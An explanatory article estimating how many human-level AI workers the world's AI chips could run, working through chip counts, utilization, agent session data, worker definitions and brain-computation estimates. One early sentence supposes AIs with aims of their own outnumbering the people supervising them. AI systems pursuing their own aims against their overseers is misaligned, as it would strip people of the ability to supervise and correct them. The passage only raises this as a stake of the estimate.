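# How many human-level AI workers could the available computing power run?

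## The calculation and the computing power it starts from

Dividing the computing power of existing chips by the computing power an AI needs to do one person's work gives an estimate of how many human-level AI workers could run at once. Published estimates range from hundreds of thousands to billions. The low end is about the size of one large corporation's workforce, and the high end is comparable to the roughly three and a half billion people who have jobs.

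Much of the worry and hope about advanced AI concerns systems far more intelligent than any person, but large numbers of human-level AIs could have some of the same effects. A developer that has trained one system able to do a person's job can copy it, and each copy can start work at once, with no upbringing or schooling. If existing chips could run a billion copies, AIs no smarter than a competent professional might rival humanity through their numbers. They might do decades of research in a year or, if they had aims of their own, heavily outnumber the people supervising them. If the chips could run only three hundred thousand, effects on that scale would require something more, such as AIs that think faster or better than people, or many more chips.

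### From chips to workers

A present-day AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a developer adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. The model produces each answer one token at a time, and a token is a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. AI workers would use computing power for inference. A developer also needs chips for training runs and experiments, so only some of its chips are free to run workers.

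Engineers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part, and rate a chip by its peak FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The world's AI chips vary in make and generation, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing each chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers by the H100's rate and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

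The number format matters again when converting H100-equivalents to FLOP/s, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's rate as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. The rate at 16 bits is about half that, roughly 10^15. Switching formats rarely changes how chips compare with each other, but running the model at 8 bits instead of 16 can double the count of workers, because the same fleet performs twice as many operations a second.

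Utilization is the share of a chip's rated performance that ends up as useful work. It is below 100% because chips stall while waiting for data from memory or other chips, and sit idle when there are few requests.

With these terms the general formula is short:

workers = (computing power × share used for inference × utilization) ÷ (computation per human-equivalent hour of work ÷ 3,600)

A human-equivalent hour is the amount of AI activity that matches one hour of a person's work. Dividing the FLOP needed for that hour by 3,600 gives a rate per second, so the numerator and denominator are both in FLOP/s.

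Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has a million H100-equivalents, or 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits. It uses half of them for inference at 20% utilization, which leaves 10^20 useful FLOP/s. If an hour of human-level work takes 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, each worker needs 10^14 FLOP/s, and the company can run a million workers. If either the hour takes ten times as much computation or utilization is 2% instead of 20%, it can run 100,000. With ten times the chips and the original assumptions, it can run ten million. A tenfold error in any factor changes the answer tenfold, and errors in the same direction multiply. If four inputs are each too favorable by a factor of three, the answer is about eighty times too high.

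However, some inputs could be wrong by more than others. Neither the inference share nor utilization can exceed 100%, so in this example perfect use of the hardware could raise the count at most tenfold, to ten million. Reaching a billion from there would take more chips or much less computation per hour of work. Published estimates differ most in how they calculate the computation per hour. Some derive it from the computation of the human brain, others from the number of tokens that would match an hour of human thought, and others from the tasks that AI systems complete. The chip supply is easier to check, because invoices and electricity use provide evidence of it.

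### The world's stock of AI chips

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power consumption of New York City, not counting the overheads of servers and buildings. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had put the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, the stock having tripled that year.

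Chip makers don't consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI has to infer most of these numbers. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch's *Methodology* describes a model that starts from the company's reported revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip types using management's remarks to investors, and divides by an estimated price for each type. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, but that hardly matters when the calculation's answers range over a factor of thousands. Evidence on other makers is thinner, and Epoch has least confidence in its numbers for Amazon's chips. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals span about a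 factor of two from bottom to top.

Chips that have been sold may not be installed yet. If installation takes one quarter, the chips in operation at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, which Epoch AI estimates at about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it takes two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million. The total for the end of 2025 can therefore range from 12 to 20 million, depending on whether it counts all chips sold or only those in operation.

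The total has grown since. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch, November 2026) found that the combined 8-bit computing power of the chips sold had risen 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian news report on the analysis, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Projecting Epoch's late-2025 figures back gives about 12 or 13 million H100-equivalents sold by the middle of 2025, which would put the total a year later somewhat above 30 million. This is a rough estimate from rounded numbers. The end of 2025 is the better date for comparing the world with individual companies, because Epoch has estimates of both for that date.

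The title of Li's analysis refers to a different measure, capacity for agentic inference, which covers the long, many-step tasks an AI worker would presumably do. That capacity grew 4.6-fold over the same year because it depends not only on arithmetic but also on memory and the links between chips, which H100-equivalents leave out. Epoch AI cautions that its conversions to H100-equivalents are approximate and most accurate for training, so they are less suited to a calculation about inference. However, the estimates of whole fleets are still given in that unit.

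### What one company has

OpenAI is the best documented case because it has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into a number of chips by dividing it by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and surrounding equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. A 1.9-gigawatt fleet would therefore amount to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it were all H100s and 2.3 million if it were all GB200s. OpenAI has a mixture, which Epoch infers from what Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. Epoch estimates the total at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

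The main doubt about this conversion is what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch gives 90% odds that the company was counting only the power of the computing equipment. If it was counting whole facilities, with their cooling and other losses, the fleet would be smaller, perhaps only a little over a million. Epoch also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 spending on rented computing, $16.3 billion, by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million. This is close enough to the power-based estimate that either number can be used for a worker count, and the agreement is reassuring because the two estimates rest on different kinds of evidence.

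Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that OpenAI used roughly half its computing in 2025 for inference and half for research and development, including training. In 2024, a larger share went to research. Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents is about 870,000, which it used to serve around a billion users. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used most of its 2025 computing budget for research and training, so not every AI developer devotes half its computing to inference.

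OpenAI's total probably omits some chips used for inference. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own chips, and Epoch AI thinks counting these could increase OpenAI's fleet by as much as a quarter. Because they are all used for inference, including them would increase the inference fleet by a larger share, as much as half, to about 1.3 million. Epoch's figure for Anthropic already includes the equivalent chips at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because Anthropic pays for them, so the two companies' totals are not quite comparable.

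Epoch AI's central estimates for four other leading American developers at the end of 2025 are 1.58 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. With OpenAI, the total is about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world's operating chips if installation takes three months and about half if it takes six. OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. In May, Epoch AI judged that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The later figures are consistent with that, but only just if installation takes six months. The rest of the world's chips serve smaller developers, openly released models that anyone can run, image and video generation, biology, robotics, and the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media.

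### Three meanings of "available"

"The available computing power" may mean the chips one company uses for inference, all the chips that company uses, or all the chips in the world. The table below shows all three for the end of 2025, with OpenAI as the company. The last column assumes that every chip in the row runs workers and uses the invented figures from the example above, 20% utilization and 10^14 FLOP/s per worker. It is meant only to show the ratios between rows.

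| Meaning of "available" | H100-equivalents | FLOP/s at 16 bits | Workers at the invented cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inference fleet | about 0.87 million | 8.7 × 10^20 | 1.7 million |
| All the chips OpenAI uses | 1.74 million | 1.7 × 10^21 | 3.5 million |
| World, in operation | 12–16 million | 1.2–1.6 × 10^22 | 24–32 million |
| World, sold | about 20 million | 2 × 10^22 | 40 million |

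The count grows 23-fold from top to bottom, even though the assumptions about what an AI can do and how much computing power an hour of its work takes stay the same. Two estimates with otherwise identical assumptions can differ by more than a factor of ten because one uses a single company's computing power and the other uses the whole world's.

Each meaning is useful for a different purpose. Counting only the inference fleet gives the number of AI workers a developer could run while its research went on as before, although it would have to turn away its customers. Counting the company's whole fleet suits a scenario in which a laboratory stops training and uses all its chips to run the model it has. This overstates the number of workers if they are AI researchers, because they would need some of the chips for their experiments.

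The world total is an upper limit. Reaching it would require running one model, or several equally good ones, on every AI chip in the world, including makes that need different software, and switching off the recommender systems. The chips' owners would also have to agree, though just five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Computing power is also concentrated by country. About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

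A company may own much more or much less computing power than it has available to run AI workers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent nearly all of it from cloud providers. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total, but about half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business, and other internal uses take a share of the rest. Google DeepMind's 1.58 million H100-equivalents are less than a third of what Google owns. An estimate of how many workers "Google" could run is therefore about three times higher if it counts everything Google owns than if it counts only Google DeepMind's share. Counting only that share also eliminates Google's lead over OpenAI.

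## What counts as one AI instance, and as one human worker

The number of workers in an estimate also depends on what counts as a worker. An AI instance may be a burst of computation lasting a few seconds or a system that does the same job for months. The human worker may be an average employee or a top AI researcher, and may be assumed to work eight hours a day or around the clock. These choices can change the count more than tenfold even when the hardware and the AI's output stay the same.

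### Calls, sessions and lasting workers

The smallest unit that could count as one AI instance is a call, which is one request to a model. The model takes in text, writes a reply and stops, usually within seconds. An AI agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a command line. After each call, the program runs the tool the model chose, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

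A session is the whole chain of calls and the text that builds up along the way. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and found an average of about 84 calls per session. Most of these calls follow from earlier ones without anyone typing anything. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) studied a Microsoft research agent and found that the application made 89% of the calls itself. A session may also start sub-agents, which work on parts of the task in their own chains, and anyone making an estimate has to state whether it counts them separately.

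A lasting worker would keep its memory from one session to the next and have a continuing job, as an employee does. Some current agents come fairly close. *TraceDance* (2026) found that users wrote only 31% of the input messages to the agent OpenClaw. The surrounding software generated the rest, including messages that prompt the agent at set times.

Counting sessions is a poor way to count lasting workers because each product divides jobs into sessions differently. GitHub's Copilot agent starts a new session whenever a developer mentions it in a comment on a proposed code change, so a single job can take many sessions, according to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026). Sessions averaged 22 tool uses for OpenClaw in *TraceDance*, 46 for agents on GitHub in *AgentLogs* (2026) and 101 in *TraceLab*.

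Suppose a developer has three sessions working on one software project for an hour. One fixes a bug, another writes tests and the third updates the documentation. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model spent an average of 11.5 seconds per step writing and 16.8 seconds running tools. At that pace, a session that never waits for a person calls the model about 127 times an hour, and the three together make about 380 calls. If one system remembers the project from week to week and handles all three tasks as part of its job, the three sessions together count as one worker.

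On average, 1.2 of the 380 calls made in an hour are running at any moment, because the model is writing for only about 41% of each session. Treating all 380 as simultaneous would overstate the number running at once about 300-fold.

Real projects show a similar spread. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a coding project whose surviving logs cover 283 sessions over 70 days. The logs contain 2,801 prompts from people, 1,197 launches of helper agents and 16,522 turns that agents took on their own. The same work could be counted as one worker, about four sessions a day or about 240 autonomous turns a day.

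### Idle time

An open session spends most of its time waiting. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, waiting for a person took 92% of the time, running tools 5% and writing by the model 3%. A few sessions that people left open for days account for most of the waiting, but capping each wait at an hour raises the model's share to only 14.5%. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,037 sessions of another coding agent and found that the median session was running the model or a tool for 20% of its lifetime.

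A waiting session uses almost no computing power, but it can occupy a lot of memory. The chips store intermediate results for the text the model has already read, so that the next call doesn't have to process it again. Arya and colleagues estimated the size of this store for Microsoft's research agent, using the published design of an older model because the designs of the models the agent uses are confidential. For the largest 1% of sessions, the store would exceed the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. At the busiest moment, 11,358 sessions were open. Keeping each session's store at its largest size from first call to last would have taken about 502 terabytes, the memory of about 6,300 H100s. The model would have been running for only 5.6% of the time this memory was in use. If that share also held at the busiest moment, the model was running in only about 640 of the 11,358 sessions.

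Memory may therefore limit the number of open sessions well before FLOP/s does. However, a session can stay open without occupying a chip's memory. In a simulation by Arya and colleagues, deleting the stored results after an hour of idleness cut the peak memory requirement 3.6-fold and raised the share of calls that had to reprocess their text only from 4.1% to 4.5%.

Shorter waits are harder to exploit. Most idle periods in the sessions that Chang and colleagues studied lasted between one and ten minutes, and the system deleted stored results after five minutes. Processing the text again made up nearly a third of the estimated cost. According to *Idleness is Relative* (2026), many waits for tools last only a few hundred milliseconds, which is often less time than it takes to move a long session's results out of the chip's memory and back. The long waits come from a small minority of tool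 uses, such as installing software or running a large set of tests. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) found that a few percent of tool uses accounted for two thirds of the waiting.

The number of AI workers depends on how many sessions one continuous stream of computation can keep going. One stream can serve about 2.4 sessions if the model writes 41% of the time, as it does while a session works without human input, or about 30 if it writes 3% of the time. The figure of 2.4 is the better guide to AI workers that replace people, because they would seldom wait for a human reply. People also spend part of an eight-hour day waiting for programs and colleagues, and employers still count it as a day's work. Comparing how much AI and human workers finish in a day is therefore fairer than comparing how busy they are at a given moment.

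### Copies, speed and hours

Even with an agreed definition of an instance, the number of copies running at once differs from the number of people whose work they match. The conversion is:

human-equivalent workers = copies × speed relative to a person × (hours the AI runs ÷ hours the person works)

One copy that runs all day at five times human speed does 120 human hours of work every 24 hours, as much as 5 people working around the clock or 15 people working eight-hour days. Allowing for weekends and holidays raises the number to about 22 people. A person who works eight hours a day, five days a week and 50 weeks a year puts in 2,000 hours a year, while the copy does the equivalent of 43,800.

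A worker-year adds a length of time, and it can also be continuous or made of ordinary working hours. The essay *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* works through a forecast by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt about a model in 2030. In the forecast, 1.8 million copies work at five times human speed and so do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. The number of years matches the number of copies only because 2.4 months is a fifth of a year. The table gives five measures of the same activity:

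| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 1.8 million |
| Equivalent people working around the clock | 9 million |
| Equivalent people working 2,000 hours a year | about 40 million |
| Continuous worker-years done in 2.4 months | 1.8 million |
| Worker-years of 2,000 hours done in 2.4 months | about 7.9 million |

Steinhardt also predicted that the model could do 2,500 years of learning in a day. In the essay's reconstruction, this figure assumes a million copies but leaves out the fivefold speed. Including the speed would give about 13,500 years, so even two numbers from the same forecast can be calculated using different conventions.

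The difference in hours also affects present-day estimates. Epoch AI calculated that a company such as OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" in 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Each is equivalent to a person working eight hours a day, so together they would match about 2.3 million people working around the clock. Epoch contrasts its figure with the roughly 100,000 workers it gets by dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain. But those brains run 24 hours a day and would count as about 300,000 workers on eight-hour days, so a factor of three in the gap comes from the difference in hours.

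Developers can also trade copies for speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid AI progress, imagines 1,000 large future chips running a model. They could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Moving from the first setting to the second cuts the number of copies 440-fold but total output only about 15-fold. The forecast uses "instance" for a model loaded onto a set of chips, and each instance can serve 440 copies at once, so counting its 1,000 instances as 1,000 workers would be a large mistake.

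Many slow copies can replace a few fast ones only when the work divides easily. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, treats a thousand hour-long math problems as an hour-long task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix may reveal the next problem. One copy at five times human speed could finish such a job sooner than 15 people, even though the two are equal under the formula. A reader replying to the essay on Steinhardt's forecast similarly objected that past some point extra copies may not speed up learning, because learning requires thinking in sequence or waiting for experiments. It is better to give the number of copies and their speed separately, because a single combined number doesn't show this limit.

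### Which humans

The amount of work counted as one human hour depends on which workers the AI is compared with. An average employee is a difficult comparison because many jobs involve physical work, which a language model can't do with any amount of computing power. A remote knowledge worker is easier to compare because all their work is done through a computer. Specialist engineers and AI researchers are a higher standard. An AI may need a larger model, more tokens or several attempts to match an hour of their work, in which case the same chips can run fewer workers.

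The definition of a worker also determines which population to compare the result with. There are about 5 billion people of working age and, according to the essay, about 30 million software engineers. Epoch AI's rough estimate for staff at the leading AI laboratories is on the order of 10,000. Seven million workers would be about 0.14% of the working-age population, nearly a quarter of the number of software engineers, or 700 times the laboratories' staff.

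The last comparison is the easiest to misuse. Epoch's figure of 7 million workers covers only tasks that AIs can already do. It would amount to 700 times the laboratories' workforce only if each AI worker could do what a laboratory employee does. Counting only the researchers among the 10,000 employees would raise the ratio, but that correction is probably small compared with the doubt about whether the AIs could do the work.

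Studies that time people on tasks also have to choose a comparison group. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, most of them from highly ranked universities. Because they were new to the projects, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor.

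The number of human workers an AI system equals can depend heavily on which humans it is compared with. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on a small set of problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Suppose an AI system completes 1,000 similar problems in a day, and each would take a contractor ten hours. The system has done 10,000 hours of contractor work, which is the work of 1,250 contractors on eight-hour days, but of only about 70 to 250 maintainers. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of these measurements, adds that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than the people it timed.

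The gap was measured on a few problems in one organisation's code, and it should be smaller for self-contained tasks, where knowing the project helps less. Experienced people also took time to become fast, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that new hires begin to generate value after around a month. An AI session that starts without any memory of the project is like the contractor each time, whereas a worker that keeps its memory could learn the project once. Comparing short sessions with freelancers is therefore reasonable, but an estimate of how many established employees AI could replace should use the employees' speed.

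### Systems that do part of a job

Epoch AI's 7 million AI workers could not replace 7 million employees, because current systems can do only some of the tasks in most jobs. There is still a good case for counting them. If an AI debugs a program that would have taken an engineer an hour, the engineer can spend that hour on something else, even if the AI can do no other part of the job. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 could do such a task for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer's time, so employers would have a strong reason to use it. Epoch also argues that, as AIs take on more tasks, its method will give at least a lower bound on their economic impact, because they will also do things no person could.

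However, the tasks an AI can't do may limit the value of the ones it can. Suppose AI can do 70% of a software engineer's work. Then 700 human-equivalent AI workers could do that share of the work of 1,000 engineers, but the rest would still need 300 engineers, however many AI workers were added. Epoch's lower bound therefore holds only if there is enough suitable work to keep all the AI workers busy.

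The 70% is invented, and the true share is hard to measure. METR's test tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score, while most jobs involve other people and less clear standards of success. Ability also varies greatly between kinds of task. METR measures it by how long people take to do the tasks that a system completes half the time, and found this length to be 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. But some tests give AIs fewer chances than people get. In a study of whether software maintainers would accept AI-written code, METR (2026) gave the models one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

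People also have to instruct the AI and check its output. If a system does tasks that would take an engineer eight hours, and the engineer spends two hours instructing it and checking the results, the saving is six hours. It is reasonable to count part of a job as hours of a specific kind of task, minus the time spent on supervision. Expressing that as a number of employees is misleading, because AI could do as much debugging as a million engineers while every employer still needed engineers for the rest of the job.

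## Dividing computing power by the computation of a human brain

Counting parts of jobs would be unnecessary if an AI could do everything a person can. The human brain is the only existing system that can, so many estimates divide the available computing power by the computation needed to match a brain. That requirement is highly uncertain, with published estimates in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s.

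*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is one of the most detailed attempts to narrow the range. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an existing one, which shows how many bricks are enough, although a better design might need fewer.

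### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts closely enough to reproduce what it can do. Nerve cells, or neurons, signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike reaches another neuron at a junction called a synapse and makes that neuron more or less likely to fire a spike of its own. The central calculation is:

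FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in all. Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Some earlier authors assumed about 100, but Lennie estimated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Multiplying the number of synapses by Carlsmith's rates gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

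In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOP, which covers another author's allowance of 40 FLOP for how a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds and leaves a margin for other complications. The total is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The model must also calculate when each neuron fires. A very simple rule applied every 10 milliseconds takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which gives at most 10^17 FLOP/s. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread slowly through the space between cells, to add little.

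These ranges match so closely partly because Carlsmith didn't derive them independently. He began with one FLOP per spike and noted that a margin of up to a hundredfold would cover many complications. The match between the ranges is therefore weak evidence that the total is right.

The total could be much too low because it assumes that a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives. If the model had to update every synapse each millisecond, even one FLOP per update would bring the total to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. Single neurons may also be more complicated than simple models allow. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the behavior of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and the network needed seven layers to be accurate. Carlsmith estimates that running it takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so 100 billion such networks would take 2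 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He gives this result limited weight because it was a single unpublished study, a smaller network might do as well, and the brain's abilities may not depend on the exact timing of every spike.

The estimate could also be much too high. Carlsmith applies the same kind of calculation to Nvidia's V100 chip, ignoring what is known about how it works. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is about 200,000 times the chip's actual performance of about 10^14 FLOP/s. Counting synapses could similarly overestimate the brain's computation if the brain uses many unreliable cells to represent one quantity. In some recordings, the activity of thousands of neighboring neurons followed only about ten underlying variables.

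### Other routes to a brain figure

The functional method starts with the computing power needed to do the work of one part of the brain, which a computer can already do, and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that matching the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, takes 10^9 calculations a second, which he scaled up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Ray Kurzweil started from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum that needed 10^8 calculations a second. That is 10,000 per neuron, or 10^15 for 100 billion neurons. The functional estimates in Carlsmith's literature review range from 10^12 to 10^15.

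This method assumes that the artificial system does the same work as the brain region it is compared with, and that the rest of the brain is similar to that region. A commenter on the online essay *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argues that brains and trained networks perform mostly the same computations because the task determines the solution, and cites studies in which language models developed activity resembling the brain's. But similar activity doesn't imply similar amounts of computation. Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one, partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex computes and partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some recent network models of retinal cells also point to much higher estimates of the brain's computation.

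Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain's power use limits how many bits it can erase each second. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that a 20-watt brain could erase at most 1.6 × 10^22 bits a second. He used a minimum of 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, but the standard formula gives about 3 × 10^-21 at body temperature, which lowers the limit to about 7 × 10^21. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than this method allows, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. A physical process can use very little energy and still take a great deal of computation to simulate.

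The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts measures this in traversed edges per second, the rate at which signals pass along the links of a network, and estimates 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 for the brain. Eight supercomputers traversed roughly one to two billion edges per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in a brain, and neither AI Impacts nor Carlsmith has investigated how similar the two ratios are.

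Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and he gives a chance of under 10% that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He calls the supporting calculations back-of-the-envelope and says that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures. The 10^15 estimate is best read as the middle of a very wide range.

### Why emulation takes more

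Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, give higher figures because they ask a different question. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a brain, and the computation it needs depends on the level of detail. Participants in a workshop they held considered three levels most plausible:

- 10^18 FLOP/s to model the network of neurons and their spikes
- 10^22 FLOP/s to model the electrical activity within the cells as well
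- 10^25 FLOP/s to model the cells' chemistry too

These numbers are also rough. Carlsmith points out that the lowest seems inconsistent with the method behind the others. Modeling 10^15 components a thousand times a second, at 10 FLOP each time, would take 10^19 FLOP per second rather than 10^18.

An AI can match the brain's performance using any method that produces equally good results, whereas an emulation has to keep the brain's own method, however inefficient that is on a computer. In one of the locust's neurons, for example, electrical processes in the cell's branches appear to carry out operations such as multiplication and taking a logarithm, which help the insect avoid collisions. A program that does the same job can multiply directly, but an emulation may have to simulate the currents that do the multiplying.

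An emulation of a particular person also has to reproduce that person's memories and skills. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats this as a separate problem of scanning the brain to find which neurons connect, through what synapses and how strongly. Until researchers know which details matter, it is safer to include more of them, which increases the computation further. An AI developer can skip the scan and train a system on the tasks themselves.

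### How many brains the chips could run

Epoch AI's January 2026 figure of about 15 million H100-equivalents comes to 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Dividing it by the brain estimates gives:

| FLOP/s per brain | Source of the figure | Full utilization | 30% utilization | 5% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low | 1.5 billion | 450 million | 75 million |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 15 million | 4.5 million | 750,000 |
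| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high | 150,000 | 45,000 | 7,500 |
| 10^18 | Emulation, spikes | 15,000 | 4,500 | 750 |
| 10^22 | Emulation, electrical activity | 1 or 2 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

Emulating one brain down to its chemistry, at 10^25 FLOP/s, would take nearly 700 times as many chips. The table counts brains that work 24 hours a day, so each count would triple if measured in workers with eight-hour days.

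Carlsmith's range alone spreads the answer over a factor of 10,000. Uncertainty about the number of chips matters far less. If the world had twice as many chips as Epoch estimates, the answer would only double.

The full-utilization column matches Carlsmith's assumption that memory and communication never slow the processors. The 5% to 30% range is Epoch AI's assumption for running present-day models, based partly on its estimates for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Software that worked like a brain might achieve lower utilization. A synapse that receives one spike a second is silent for 999 milliseconds out of every 1,000, and chips running current neural networks often spend time multiplying by zero. Unless engineers found a way to skip the silent synapses, most of the arithmetic would be wasted.

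Memory could be an even tighter limit. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reported that the synapse strengths in his brain simulation would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so his program regenerated the connections at every step instead of storing them. Storing the strengths would take the memory of about 125,000 H100s, although a single H100 supplies 10^15 FLOP/s. But copies of one AI could share most of their stored parameters, so the memory needed wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of copies. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for synapses, and using them would roughly double every count in the table.

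### Brains and present-day models

An estimate of the brain's computation suggests how much computing power might be enough for a human-level AI worker with the right software, which may be very hard to create. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, enough for 400 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but nobody had software that would have let it do the work of 400 people.

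The brain figure also doesn't measure how much computation a present-day model uses. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce a token. The brain calculation counts 10^15 FLOP/s as one worker, but that much useful computation would let many copies of GPT-5 produce a total of about 1,700 to 10,000 tokens a second, far more than one person could think or write.

This helps explain why Epoch got a much lower number when it applied the brain method to OpenAI. In 2025 it estimated that OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run its models, and that they could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. One brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the chips could match the computation of about 116,000 brains, which Epoch rounds to 100,000. The daily total already allows for 5% to 30% utilization, so reducing the result for utilization would count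 the same loss twice.

Epoch's own estimate of 7 million workers is about 60 times larger than this count, not around 500 times larger, as Epoch says. A ratio of 500 would require an estimate of 50 to 60 million, so the figure may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation. If both counts assume the same working hours, the gap falls to about 20 times.

The 20-fold gap between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing power it takes to match a brain. The estimates would agree if it took 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is well within Carlsmith's range. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the brain method would give the higher count. Epoch acknowledges that both approaches are highly uncertain. Its comparison is better evidence that the result depends on the chosen brain figure than that the brain method always gives low counts.

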